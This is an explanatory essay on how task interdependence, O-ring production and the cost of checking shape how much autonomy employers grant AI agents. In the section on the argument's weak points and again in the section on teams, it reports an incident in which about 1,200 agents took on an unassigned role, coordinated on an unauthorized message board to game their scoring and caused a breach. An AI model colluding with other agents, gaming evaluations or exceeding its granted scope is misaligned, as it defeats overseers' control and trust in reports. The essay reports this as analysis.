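# Does task interdependence limit how much autonomy AI agents are given?

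## Tasks, jobs and the scope given to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, to reach a goal. Employers differ widely in how much they let an agent do before a person checks its work. Most jobs consist of tasks that depend on one another. Some economists argue that this dependence makes it expensive to have a machine do one part of a job unsupervised, so AI will stay in narrow, supervised roles, especially in management, law and government. The argument matters for AI safety because, if it is right, fewer agents will be able to do serious damage on their own.

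*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides a data scientist's work into five steps: defining the business question, fetching the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. In its example, the scientist does the first and last steps by hand, AI does the three in between, and the scientist checks only the draft report. If the AI pulled the wrong table, the scientist will either notice an odd number in the report or miss the mistake.

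A current model could probably propose a passable business question and make the slides, but the scientist keeps those two steps because of how they connect to other steps and other people. The value of all the later work depends on the question, and somebody has to answer for the findings when a manager objects to them. The standard economic account of automation largely leaves out reasons of this kind.

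### Jobs as sets of tasks

That account is the task-based model, in which economists ask which of an accountant's tasks a machine can do, and at what price, rather than whether it can replace the accountant. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024), in *Tasks At Work*, trace the idea to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which growth comes from innovations that move product lines from labour to capital. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, applied it to computers. They argued that computers take over tasks that workers can do by following explicit rules, and complement workers in open-ended problem-solving and complex communication. On that view, computers take over much of a payroll clerk's work but complement a negotiator's, because the two jobs contain different tasks.

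Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later gave the model its current form. A smartphone, in Acemoglu and colleagues' example, requires design, chip-making, assembly, quality control, advertising and transport, and for each task a firm chooses among kinds of worker and kinds of machine. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, writes the output of a single task $x$ as

$$y_x = \sum_g \psi_{gx}\,\ell_{gx} + \psi_{kx}\,k_x$$

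Here $\ell_{gx}$ is the labour that workers of skill group $g$ put into the task, $k_x$ is the capital (software or equipment) the firm uses for it, and each $\psi$ is a productivity. The plus signs mean that labour and capital are perfect substitutes within a task, which is a strong assumption. Restrepo defends it with cases such as the welding robot, which does the same narrow task as a human welder, and notes that one can relax it where a machine still needs a person to tend it.

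When labour and capital are perfect substitutes in a task, the firm uses whichever costs less per unit. Labour costs $w_g/\psi_{gx}$ per unit of the task, where $w_g$ is the wage. Capital costs $1/(\psi_{kx} q_x)$, where $q_x$ is how efficiently the economy produces that kind of capital. A clerk who earns $40 an hour and reconciles ten accounts an hour costs $4 an account; if software does an account for $1, the firm gives the task to the software. In this model, automation happens when $q_x$ rises from zero and a machine becomes available for a task that only people could do before. The clerk loses the task, which Restrepo calls the displacement effect, and the firm's costs fall, which he calls the productivity effect. The net effect on wages depends on the size of each.

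Evidence from earlier automation supports the task model. Acemoglu and colleagues followed 500 groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016 and found that the relative wage of a group that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation fell by 12 percent. Automation and the creation of new tasks together accounted for between 67 and 84 percent of the change in wage differences between groups. Economists who say that task models leave out something about AI therefore have to explain why these models worked so well for robots and office software.

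The most likely explanation is that the model treats a machine's productivity at one task as independent of how the other tasks are done. Restrepo does link tasks through an elasticity of substitution $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below one, tasks are complements, so a car maker who gets cheaper welding still needs painting and spends a larger share of the budget on it. But the welding robot's own productivity, $\psi_{kx}$, is the same whoever painted the car. Demirer and colleagues object that standard models view tasks as "technologically independent", which leaves out the order in which people do them and the way firms group them into jobs. Independence is a fair approximation for a welding robot in a production line that engineers designed around it, but a poor one for an agent whose analysis can be no better than the data another agent fetched.

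### Task exposure scores and the assumption behind the adding

Task independence matters most when researchers go from tasks to whole jobs. The usual tool is a task exposure score, which measures the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023). For each activity in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, people and a language model judged whether access to an AI tool would cut the time needed by at least half with no loss of quality. The results were then added up by occupation. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang et al., 2026) reports the 2023 paper's headline estimate that 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have at least half.

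The effects of automating individual tasks add up to the effect on the whole job only if the tasks are separable, meaning that automating task A has no effect on the productivity of task B. The economist Alex Imas describes this assumption in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* and thinks it is almost certainly false for most real jobs.

The data scientist example shows that the same exposure score can go with different time savings, depending on whether the steps rely on one another. Suppose each of the five steps takes a person two hours, and AI halves the time for fetching, analysing and drafting. Three of the five steps count as exposed, so the score is 60 percent, and AI saves three hours out of ten. Now suppose that one time in four the AI fetches the wrong data, a mistake the scientist would not have made, and that the scientist discovers it only in the finished draft.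 The scientist then has to redo all three steps with the AI, at an hour each. Averaged over all projects, the rework takes 45 minutes, which reduces the saving to two and a quarter hours. If the three steps were unrelated, the scientist would have to repeat only the fetching, which would take an average of 15 minutes, and the exposure score would still be 60 percent.

Dependence between tasks can also favor giving AI more of the work. If a scientist is going to read the final draft anyway, letting the AI do the analysis as well adds no further round of checking. Demirer and colleagues base their theory of chains on that saving. A chain is a run of consecutive AI steps with one human check at the end. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study O-ring production, in which the qualities of tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole. They conclude that when tasks are complements,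 indices that add up task-level risk overstate how many workers AI will displace. The two theories depart from these additive indices in different ways, and neither simply shows that AI will do less.

Eloundou and colleagues wrote that if a list of tasks is a bad description of how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund and colleagues describe a test of how robust such scores are, in which Yin and colleagues applied the same rubric with three newer models as judges. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models. The models disagreed most on supervisory roles and on occupations that mix thinking with physical work, so the scores are least consistent for the managerial jobs where the claim about narrow roles is supposed to hold best.

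Some newer indices no longer use a simple sum, at least within a task. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a language model splits each task into two to five subtasks, rates each one, and labels the whole task by its bottleneck, defined as the subtasks that take up most of the worker's time. A two-minute approval would therefore have little effect on the label, even if a week of other people's work depended on it.

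### Autonomous scope

Autonomous scope is how much an employer lets an AI agent do without a human check. It differs from exposure scores, which measure what AI could speed up. Its four dimensions don't necessarily increase together.

| Dimension | What it measures | An agent high on this dimension and low on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked run | How long, or for how many steps, the agent works before a person looks | Spends a night cleaning an isolated copy of a dataset |
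| Range of tasks | How many kinds of work the agent may take on | Helps an analyst with every part of the job, one answer at a time, while the analyst reads each answer |
| Permissions | Which systems, records and money the agent can read, change or spend | Deletes expired records from a company's live database, a short job with a single purpose |
| Power to commit others | Whether the agent's decisions bind people | Quotes prices in a customer chat that the company then has to honour |

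An AI agent that deletes records has a narrow role by any ordinary description, because it has one task that takes a few minutes. However, it can also destroy a company's customer database within hours.

Power to commit others is the least familiar of the four. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation's authority structure in terms of who can request, decide, approve, override and oblige. It uses economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision, which often goes to whoever has the relevant knowledge. The distinction also applies to agents. If a loan officer signs whatever an agent recommends, the officer still holds formal authority, but the agent has real authority. Verification, a human's check of an agent's output before anyone uses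 it, limits the agent's scope only to the extent that the human would sometimes reject the output.

An agent's scope is also separate from its capability. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) describes exposure as how much AI helps with a task whose owner stays the same, and delegation as a change of owner. In its radiology example, a model can speed up the writing of a report, but a licensed radiologist must still read the images and sign. Its contrasting example is bank reconciliation, where a model that could only talk saved the bookkeeper little time. An agent with access to both the statement and the ledger finishes the job, and its permissions mattered as much as its intelligence. An employer can also give an agent more scope than its capability warrants, for example by letting it delete data from a database whose labels it misreads.

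Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño tried to measure delegation across the economy. Two language models rated 18,796 O\*NET task statements on a four-level ladder:

- no meaningful role for an agent;
- augmentation, in which a person does the task with AI help at each step;
- partial delegation, in which the agent does substantial parts from start to finish but a person performs an essential step or reviews the result;
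- full delegation, in which the person only assigns the task and accepts the outcome.

Weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2 percent of task time can be at least partly delegated to the agents of October 2026, and 2.5 percent can be fully delegated. For each task, the models also recorded the barriers to delegation, which could be physical constraints, accountability (law, licence or liability requires a human), trust between people, or a lack of access to systems and places.

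Across occupations, the delegability scores correlate at 0.93 with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, so ranking jobs by how far AI could help gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how far an agent could take over. The two measures differ in depth, and the gap between 35.2 and 2.5 percent covers work in which a human still does or checks something essential. The ratings concern technical feasibility, not what employers do or what the law allows. Language models made most of them, though a blind human rating of 300 tasks agreed well. The 2.5 percent is therefore an estimate of what agents could finish alone to a competent worker's standard, and employers may grant them less scope than that or more.

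### Three forms of task interdependence

Two tasks are interdependent if the value or cost of one depends on how, when or by whom the other is done. In 1967 the sociologist James D. Thompson divided interdependence into three forms, which Barres and colleagues use to classify the conditions agents encounter in organisations.

In pooled interdependence, people work largely apart and contribute to a common result. For example, three analysts might each write a report on a different region for the same client. A poor report on one region hurts the client's opinion of all three analysts, but none of them needs to know what the others are doing.

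In sequential interdependence, the output of one task is the input of another, as when the data scientist analyzes data that somebody fetched. Errors and delays in one task carry over to later ones.

In reciprocal interdependence, each task supplies inputs to the other, and the people doing them have to adjust as they go. The economist Luis Garicano gives the example of the head of engineering at a manufacturing plant, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026). She decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and how to lay them out, and negotiates the plan with the workers and her superiors. The machines determine whom she needs to hire, the workers' objections change the layout, and a new layout may rule out a machine, so she cannot finish any one of these decisions and pass it on.

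Thompson treated the forms of interdependence as cumulative. Work with sequential dependence also has pooled dependence, and work with reciprocal dependence has both. Each form calls for more coordination than the one before. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists his proposition that organisations use committees for sequential dependence that crosses departmental lines, and task forces or project groups for reciprocal dependence. The scheme ranks the forms but gives no unit of measurement, so it cannot be used to tell whether a job with many pooled links is more interdependent than a job with one reciprocal link.

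The forms of interdependence also differ in where a person can check the agent's work. An employer can judge an agent's report on one region by itself once it is finished. In a sequence, each hand-over is a natural checkpoint, and the employer can decide how many to use. With reciprocal work, there may be no finished piece to inspect until everything is finished, and by then many decisions depend on the agent's early choices and are hard to change.

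Some of the data scientist's five steps depend on each other in both directions. The question determines which data to fetch, but a scientist who discovers that the company never recorded cancellations will go back and change the question. Demirer and colleagues model production as an ordered sequence, which accounts for how the analysis depends on the data but not for how the data can change the question.

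A task's interdependence is distinct from its technical difficulty. Barres and colleagues separate technical difficulty, which is how hard a task is when the worker already has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act, from organisational difficulty, which arises when the worker has to get those from other people. For example, after a merger, someone in human resources has to determine the service dates of a group of employees. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of these sources contradict one another while others are confidential. By contrast, a hard engineering problem with a complete specification may take an expert weeks and involve nobody else. The number of people doesn't matter in itself, since many people whose work is independent need little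 coordination.

Most tests of AI focus on technical difficulty. Barres and colleagues used a language model to review 522 prominent AI benchmarks and found that only 118 claimed to include any of six organisational conditions. Task interdependence was one of the less common conditions. Rising benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about whether agents can handle interdependent work.

A task's length is also an unreliable guide to its interdependence. Checking ten thousand scanned invoices for a missing date takes a long time, but each invoice is independent of the others, whereas approving an exception to a price list takes a minute and can disrupt every other customer's contract. Longer jobs tend to contain more hand-overs, so length and interdependence often go together, though not linearly. In Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's ratings, full delegation is most common for tasks that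 take a person about 12 minutes, and rarer for both shorter and longer ones.

### Where the walls are

Dependence is rarely spread evenly. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when interactions are strong within its parts and weak, but not negligible, between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly well insulated rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles at a single temperature within a few hours, and the whole building does so within a few days. The rooms behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature.

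Simon thought that organisations are made up of departments whose members interact heavily with each other and much less with other departments. If so, an employer who gives an agent part of a department's work and leaves the rest to people will need constant coordination between them. An employer who gives the agent all of the department's work will need much less, and may only have to check the overall results occasionally. Heavy interdependence within a department is therefore a reason to delegate all of its work or none of it. The choice depends on whether an agent can do all the work and whether anyone is willing to let it.

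### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that interdependence keeps agents out of trouble can now be set down in order.

1. Much valuable work consists of interdependent tasks.
2. Interdependence makes it costly to delegate part of such work to an agent without checks.
3. Employers therefore give agents narrow, supervised roles, most of all in management, law and government.
4. The danger from an agent grows with its autonomous scope.
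5. So exposure to dangerous action, the opportunity for agents to cause serious harm through actions no human has checked, stays limited.

This argument is a reconstruction. Garicano comes closest to its first half in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, a reply to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and Microsoft AI that AI will soon take over much white-collar work. Garicano argues that firms buy bundles of tasks, that a bundle is strong when separating one task from the rest costs a lot, and that someone accountable must have the right to decide matters that contracts did not foresee. The essay is about whether people keep their jobs and does not discuss dangerous agents. People can also keep their jobs while agents have wide scope. For example, an accountant may stay employed and sign every return even though an agent prepares four hundred of them and she reads only six.

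The argument's first weak point is the step from costly delegation to narrow roles, which assumes that employers delegate work one part at a time. If the expense comes from passing work back and forth between agent and human, an employer can also reduce it by giving the agent a longer run of steps, or a whole cluster of interdependent tasks (a room in Simon's building). Interdependence would then support wider scope. Both responses are rational. Which one firms choose, and how reliable agents have to be before firms switch, are empirical questions.

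It is also unclear how much, if any, of the caution in law and government comes from interdependence. A statute that requires a human signature keeps a human involved even when the task depends on no other task. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe this as an accountability barrier. A change in the law might therefore immediately change an agent's scope, even if the work remained just as interdependent.

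An agent's role can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. Task interdependence mostly affects the range of tasks an agent holds and how long it runs before somebody checks its work. It has much less effect on permissions. An employer who splits off one small, separable task may readily grant broad access because the task looks contained. Yet permissions and the power to make commitments on others' behalf seem likely to matter more for harm than the number of different things an agent does in a day. Even if employers keep roles narrow and danger grows with scope, it doesn't follow that narrow roles limit the danger, because the roles may be narrow in tasks while the danger comes from permissions.

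Finally, scope is what an agent *may* do. Barres and colleagues recount the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents took on a role that no employer had given them. They coordinated through an unauthorized message board to try to game how they were scored, and the episode led to a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

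## The O-ring model, in which every task must go well

The simplest model of why employers might hesitate to leave agents unchecked comes from development economics. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven, because cold weather had caused the O-rings, rubber seals in a booster rocket, to malfunction. The shuttle was lost even though nearly all of its thousands of components worked. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, argued that in much ordinary production, too, one failure can ruin the whole. A company with an excellent product, factory and accounts department can still fail because of bad marketing.

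Kremer defines a worker's quality at a task, $q$, as the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A $q$ of 0.95 could describe a cook who ruins one dish in twenty, or one whose dishes are always worth 5 percent less than they should be. Leaving out capital, expected output is

$$y = nB\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $B$ is output per worker when every task goes perfectly, and the $\prod$ sign means that the qualities multiply.

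Small error rates can greatly reduce a product's value because the model multiplies the quality of every task. If ten people each work at 99 percent quality, the product keeps 90 percent of its value, but if they each work at 90 percent, it keeps only 35 percent. With a hundred tasks, even 99 percent quality on each leaves only 37 percent of the value.

The value of a reliable worker also depends on the others. Improving one of the ten tasks from 90 to 99 percent adds about 8 percentage points to the product's value if the other nine people work at 99 percent, but only 3.5 points if they work at 90 percent. Kremer concluded that firms will match workers of similar skill, which would explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. By the same reasoning, a firm with careful staff loses the most by bringing in an agent that succeeds nine times in ten.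 The firm can't make up for the agent's mistakes by running two of them, because Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers can't replace one good one.

The argument so far is a reason to keep agents away from interdependent work until they are about as good as the people who do it. But in Kremer's model each worker does one task, while in most jobs one person does several.

### How a machine can improve the worker's other tasks

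Gans and Goldfarb apply Kremer's multiplication to the tasks within a single job. In Imas's account of their model, a worker divides $h$ hours among $n$ tasks, and spending $h_s$ hours on task $s$ produces a quality of $a h_s$, where $a$ is the worker's productivity. The firm can instead rent a machine for $r$ per task, which does the task at a fixed quality $\theta$ and takes none of the worker's time.

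Since the tasks are alike, the worker does best by giving each of them $h/n$ hours, and output is $(ah/n)^n$. If the firm automates $k$ tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the remaining $n-k$, and output becomes

$$\theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Setting this above the original output and solving for $\theta$ gives the condition for automation to raise output:

$$\theta > \frac{ah}{n}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

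The first factor, $ah/n$, is the worker's quality on each task before automation. The second is below one whenever the worker still has at least one task. A machine can therefore be worse than the person it replaces and still raise output, because the person does the remaining tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this improvement the focus effect. In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one of them needs only 39 percent of the worker's earlier quality on that task to raise output.

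The focus effect gets weaker as the worker runs out of other tasks. Suppose $m$ manual tasks remain and the firm considers automating one more. In units where $ah = 1$, so that a worker who spends all day on one task does it with a quality of 1, output rises only if

$$\theta > \frac{(m-1)^{m-1}}{m^m}$$

The values below are an illustration calculated from this formula, and not figures from Gans and Goldfarb.

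| Manual tasks left ($m$) | Worker's quality on each | Machine quality needed | Needed quality as a share of the worker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The third column rises steeply, mostly because the worker does each remaining task better as the number of tasks falls. The last column hardly changes until the final row, where it doubles. When the firm automates the last manual task, the worker has no other task to spend the freed hours on, so the machine has to match a person who gives that one task full attention.

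All of this assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. A radiologist who spends three times as long on a scan probably does not read it three times as well, and if extra time added nothing, the machine would have to match the worker from the first task onwards. Workers may also spend the time on other things. In the survey for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), time savings allowed AI users to spend 1.3 percentage points more of their working time on leisure, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) considers workers who put extra hours into the tasks they enjoy, whether or not the firm wants them to. A firm may then automate a task to stop people from spending too long on it. Both effects make the focus effect smaller than the formula implies, but neither removes it.

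### Why a firm may automate nothing, then two tasks at once

The firm also has to pay for the machines. In an example with invented prices, a job has three tasks, again with $ah = 1$. A day's output sells for $1,000 if it is perfect, and a machine rents for $100 a day per task. A worker who does all three tasks reaches a quality of one third on each, so the day's output sells for 1/27 of $1,000, or about $37. The table shows daily sales minus rental, leaving out the wage because it is the same in every column.

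| Machine quality | No machines | One machine | Two machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | $37 | $20 | $30 |
| 0.50 | $37 | $25 | $50 |

At a quality of 0.48 the firm does best with no machines, and at 0.50 with two. At this rental, one machine is not the best choice at any quality. A machine on one task raises the value of a machine on another, so two machines together become profitable at a lower quality than one alone. This is why Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt machines in bundles even if the machines improve smoothly.

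A third machine would replace the worker, so the firm would save a wage $W$ as well as losing some quality. If a perfect product sells for $P$, the firm lets the last worker go when

$$P\,\theta^{n-1}(1-\theta) < W - r$$

The left side is what the worker adds to sales by doing the last task better than a machine would. Suppose machines have reached a quality of 0.8 and the worker, now more productive, earns $200 a day. With two machines and the worker, the firm sells $640 worth of product and keeps $240 after paying for the worker and machines. With three machines and no worker, it sells $512 worth and keeps $212, so the worker stays. At a quality of 0.9, the firm keeps $410 with the worker and $429 without, so it switches entirely to machines, although the product gets worse.

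*Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Doing one task often makes a person better at related tasks, so workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do to stay good at the ones it can't. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks therefore has little or no effect on output, and automating the rest has a larger effect. Demirer and colleagues also find uneven returns to better AI, but because of the cost of checking its work.

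### Jobs with few tasks

Imas concludes that firms have the most reason to automate jobs with few tasks, because a firm can stop paying a worker only once it has automated the last task in the job. A firm will more readily spend $10 million to automate a task if it is the only manual task left in a job than if 19 others remain. His main example is long-haul trucking, which employs many of the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks for a living. Others do most of the loading and logistics, so a truck that drives itself reliably leaves the driver with little to do. A management consultant does research, analysis, slides, client meetings and several other things, and still has a job after AI takes over the analysis and the slides. The consultant nonetheless has a far higher exposure score than the driver.

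Imas is writing about employment, but the example also matters for how much autonomy agents are given. Like the agent that deletes records, a self-driving truck has a narrow role and can do great damage, and it runs for hours with nobody checking each decision. If jobs with few tasks are automated first, some of the earliest agents to work without supervision will have similarly narrow but dangerous roles.

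A commenter on Imas's essay objects that jobs with many tasks may only look safe. A firm might ignore a 20-task job for years while others automate 19 of the tasks, then find that it can replace the worker with a single investment. The commenter writes that workers will be "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not".

Gans and Goldfarb's equations support the commenter. In a ten-task job where machines do nine tasks and a perfect product sells for $1,000, the expression $P\theta^{9}(1-\theta)$ gives the amount the last worker adds:

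| Machine quality | What the last worker adds to sales |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | $1 |
| 0.80 | $27 |
| 0.90 | $39 |
| 0.99 | $9 |

The worker's contribution grows about fortyfold as machines improve from 0.5 to 0.9, then falls by three quarters as they improve from 0.9 to 0.99. With more tasks, the peak comes later and the fall is sharper. Rising wages for people who work alongside agents are therefore poor evidence that those people will keep their roles. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans accepts the milder claim that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the worker may be contributing more just as the firm's alternative to employing them improves.

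Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds the same reversal across a whole economy. Partial automation of a complex task raises demand for the remaining human work, while full automation lowers demand for human work. Marginal Revolution, which reprinted the abstract of Gans and Goldfarb, added that labour's share "is unlikely to collapse". In Gans and Goldfarb's model, this holds only while firms keep people on at least one task.

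### What the remaining human does

The O-ring model can support two expectations about agents' scope, depending on how good the machines are. Scope may stay limited, because the firm keeps a person on the task that machines do worst, and that task becomes more valuable as the machines improve. It may also grow in large steps, with several tasks going to agents together once quality passes a threshold. In the three-task example, an agent does none of the job at a quality of 0.48, two thirds of it at 0.50, and all of it at 0.9. If firms behave roughly this way, an employer's cautious use of agents this year is weak evidence of what it will allow after the next improvement.

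Even when a person still does some of the tasks, the model includes no human supervision of the machine. Automated tasks take no human time, so the worker spends all her hours on the remaining manual tasks. Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can put more care into strategy. The model does not cover whether the lawyer reads the agent's review before relying on it, or whether an accountant reads the returns she signs.

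Checking the AI's work would take up some of the time that the focus effect relies on. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time and attention between working unaided and supervising an AI tool. The worker adopts the tool if it is strong at whatever is scarce in that job. Adoption can be partial or complete, and a small improvement near the adoption threshold can change usage a great deal in some jobs and not at all in others. Adoption can therefore jump even when machines need supervision.

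### Teams

The O-ring model leaves out the effect of teammates watching one another. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team that works in sequence. Each worker sees whether the previous one made an effort, while the manager sees only whether the project succeeded. Each person's effort adds more when others also work, so if one worker shirks, the next sees it and shirks too, as does everyone after. Because nobody wants to be the first to shirk, the manager can keep the whole team working for less pay.

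An AI agent in this model always works, whatever the person before it did, so it interrupts the chain reaction. The manager has to weigh the wage she saves against the higher pay the others now need. In a team of three, she never replaces the middle worker, who passes on information about effort. She sometimes replaces the first worker and most often replaces the last, who earns the most. She does better by assigning the AI at random from project to project, and sometimes by leaving it idle. In a star-shaped team, where one person connects all the others, she never replaces that person.

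In Cheng and colleagues' model, a manager who has the option of automating only some of a worker's tasks always prefers to automate all or none of them, so an agent gets a whole role or no role. The workers who stay are those through whom information flows, which fits the idea that coordination is hard to hand over.

A version of Kremer's own model leads to a different conclusion about who should go last. He considers production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the earlier work was acceptable. A late mistake destroys more work than an early one, so the most reliable worker should go last. If people are more reliable than agents, that should be a person. The two models lead to different conclusions because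 Kremer's workers make mistakes, whereas Cheng and colleagues' workers choose whether to make an effort. Mistakes seem the more relevant failure for agents, although the July 2026 incident, in which agents tried to game their scores, suggests that we also can't assume an AI always does the work it was given.

### When errors do not multiply

The O-ring model justifies less caution when people can repair a failed task, as they often can. Suppose a job has ten one-hour steps and each goes right 90 percent of the time. If workers discover mistakes only at the end and then have to start over, a good product takes 29 hours of work on average. If they notice each mistake immediately but still have to start over, it takes 19 hours. If they can redo just the failed step, it takes 11 hours, compared with 10 if nothing went wrong. People can usually redo a failed step in a shared document or a piece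 of software under test, but not in a rocket launch.

The model's case for caution is thus strongest for actions that nobody can undo, such as paying a fraudster or deleting records without a backup. These are also among the actions that matter most for safety. However, $q$ measures only the value that the firm's product loses, so a firm that follows the model will be careful with an agent only to the extent that mistakes spoil what the firm sells. A product worth $1,000 can lose at most $1,000 in the equation, even if the agent's mistake also costs a stranger $1 million.

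In some work, quantity can make up for quality. Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, proposes that an economy contains both O-ring jobs and "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one. Agents are well suited to foolproof jobs because running more copies costs little. Searching for a security flaw suits them even better, since only one attempt has to succeed. Ten independent attempts that each have a 10 percent chance will find the flaw 65 percent of the time. For work like this, an employer has little reason to wait for a reliable agent before letting many unreliable ones run unchecked for long periods, and the caution that O-ring production encourages does not apply.

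Firms can also find another way to make the product. In empiricrafting's *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss Kremer's paper and roughly guess that O-ring logic has a weight of 80 percent for individuals but 20 to 30 percent for the economy as a whole. Benzell points out that the shuttle was once the only way for Americans to reach space, and that there are now two or three ways, each with its own weak link. Employers can likewise redesign a job around what an agent does badly, so interdependence will probably limit agents less after a few years than in the first months.

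Other production punishes a weak part more harshly than multiplication does. When qualities multiply, doubling one makes up for halving another, so a superb machine can compensate for a mediocre one. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, tasks are poorer substitutes than that. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives their formula for the gain from doing one set of tasks infinitely well:

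$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Here $s$ is the set's share of costs and $\sigma$, which is below one, measures how easily other tasks can substitute for it. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If $\sigma$ is one half, infinitely productive AI in software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. The importance of the remaining human work again depends on whether some tasks always need people. In the scenario where they do, labour's share of income approaches 100 percent. When machines can do everything, growth explodes.

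Finally, agents can check one another. If a second agent catches half the mistakes in each of ten steps, the success rate per step rises from 90 to 95 percent, and the chance that all ten go right rises from 35 to 60 percent. If it catches nine in ten mistakes, that chance rises to 90 percent, the same as for a team of people who each do their step correctly 99 percent of the time. An employer could then remove the human without waiting for a better model.

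These figures assume that the two agents make mistakes independently, as Kremer assumes of his workers, but copies of the same model often fail on the same awkward cases. This overlap raises the success rate of the steps themselves. If all ten steps failed on the same one project in ten, the other nine projects would come out perfect, and the success rate would be 90 percent instead of 35. But a checker that failed on the same cases would approve the tenth project. An employer who sees nine good projects and no complaint from the checker has good reason to give the agents more scope, but has learned little about what happens in the tenth.

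## Handing an agent a whole chain of steps

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, nobody spends any time checking the machines. Demirer and colleagues make checking the main cost of using AI. Their firm has to complete an ordered sequence of steps and wants to use as little human time as possible. It can handle each step in one of three ways:

- manual: a person does the step without AI, which takes a time $t^M$;
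- augmented: AI does the step, and a person writes the request and checks the result, which takes $t^A$ for each attempt;
- automated: AI does the step and passes its output straight to another AI step, so no person spends time on it.

AI gets step $i$ right with probability $q_i$. If the person finds a mistake, the AI tries again until the result passes. On average, this takes $1/q_i$ attempts, so an augmented step that needs $t^A$ of human time per attempt takes $t^A/q_i$ in total.

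In a chain, every step except the last is automated, and the output that the person checks is right only if every step went right. For a chain that runs from step $\ell$ to step $r$,

$$\text{expected human time} = \frac{t_r^A}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \dots \times q_r}$$

The probabilities multiply like the qualities in Kremer's model, but here a mistake means the person has to do one more check, whereas in Kremer's model it destroys part of the product's value. A person always checks a single AI step between two human steps, so AI works unsupervised only inside a chain.

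### Why AI gets a step that people do better

The main example in the paper by Demirer and colleagues has three steps. They give only numbers, so suppose the numbers are minutes and the worker is a clerk closing a month's accounts. She reads a pile of invoices and records the amounts, assigns each amount to a department, and draws up a summary whose totals must match the departments' own records.

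| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI succeeds | AI with its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the amounts | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2. Assign them to departments | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3. Draw up the summary | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides step by step, the clerk does the first two steps by hand and AI does the third. This takes 35.4 minutes of her time. AI is nearly always right about the amounts, but she can check them only by reading the invoices again, so it saves her no time. On step 2, AI is wrong more than half the time.

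If AI does all three steps and the clerk checks only the summary, 26 percent of the summaries are right. She checks about four on average to get one that passes, at four minutes each, so her expected time is $4/(0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.9)$, or 15.6 minutes.

| Arrangement | Clerk's time |
|---|---|
| Clerk does steps 1 and 2, AI does step 3 | 35.4 |
| Clerk does step 1, AI chains steps 2 and 3 | 39.8 |
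| AI chains steps 1 and 2, then does step 3 with a separate check | 16.7 |
| AI chains all three steps | 15.6 |

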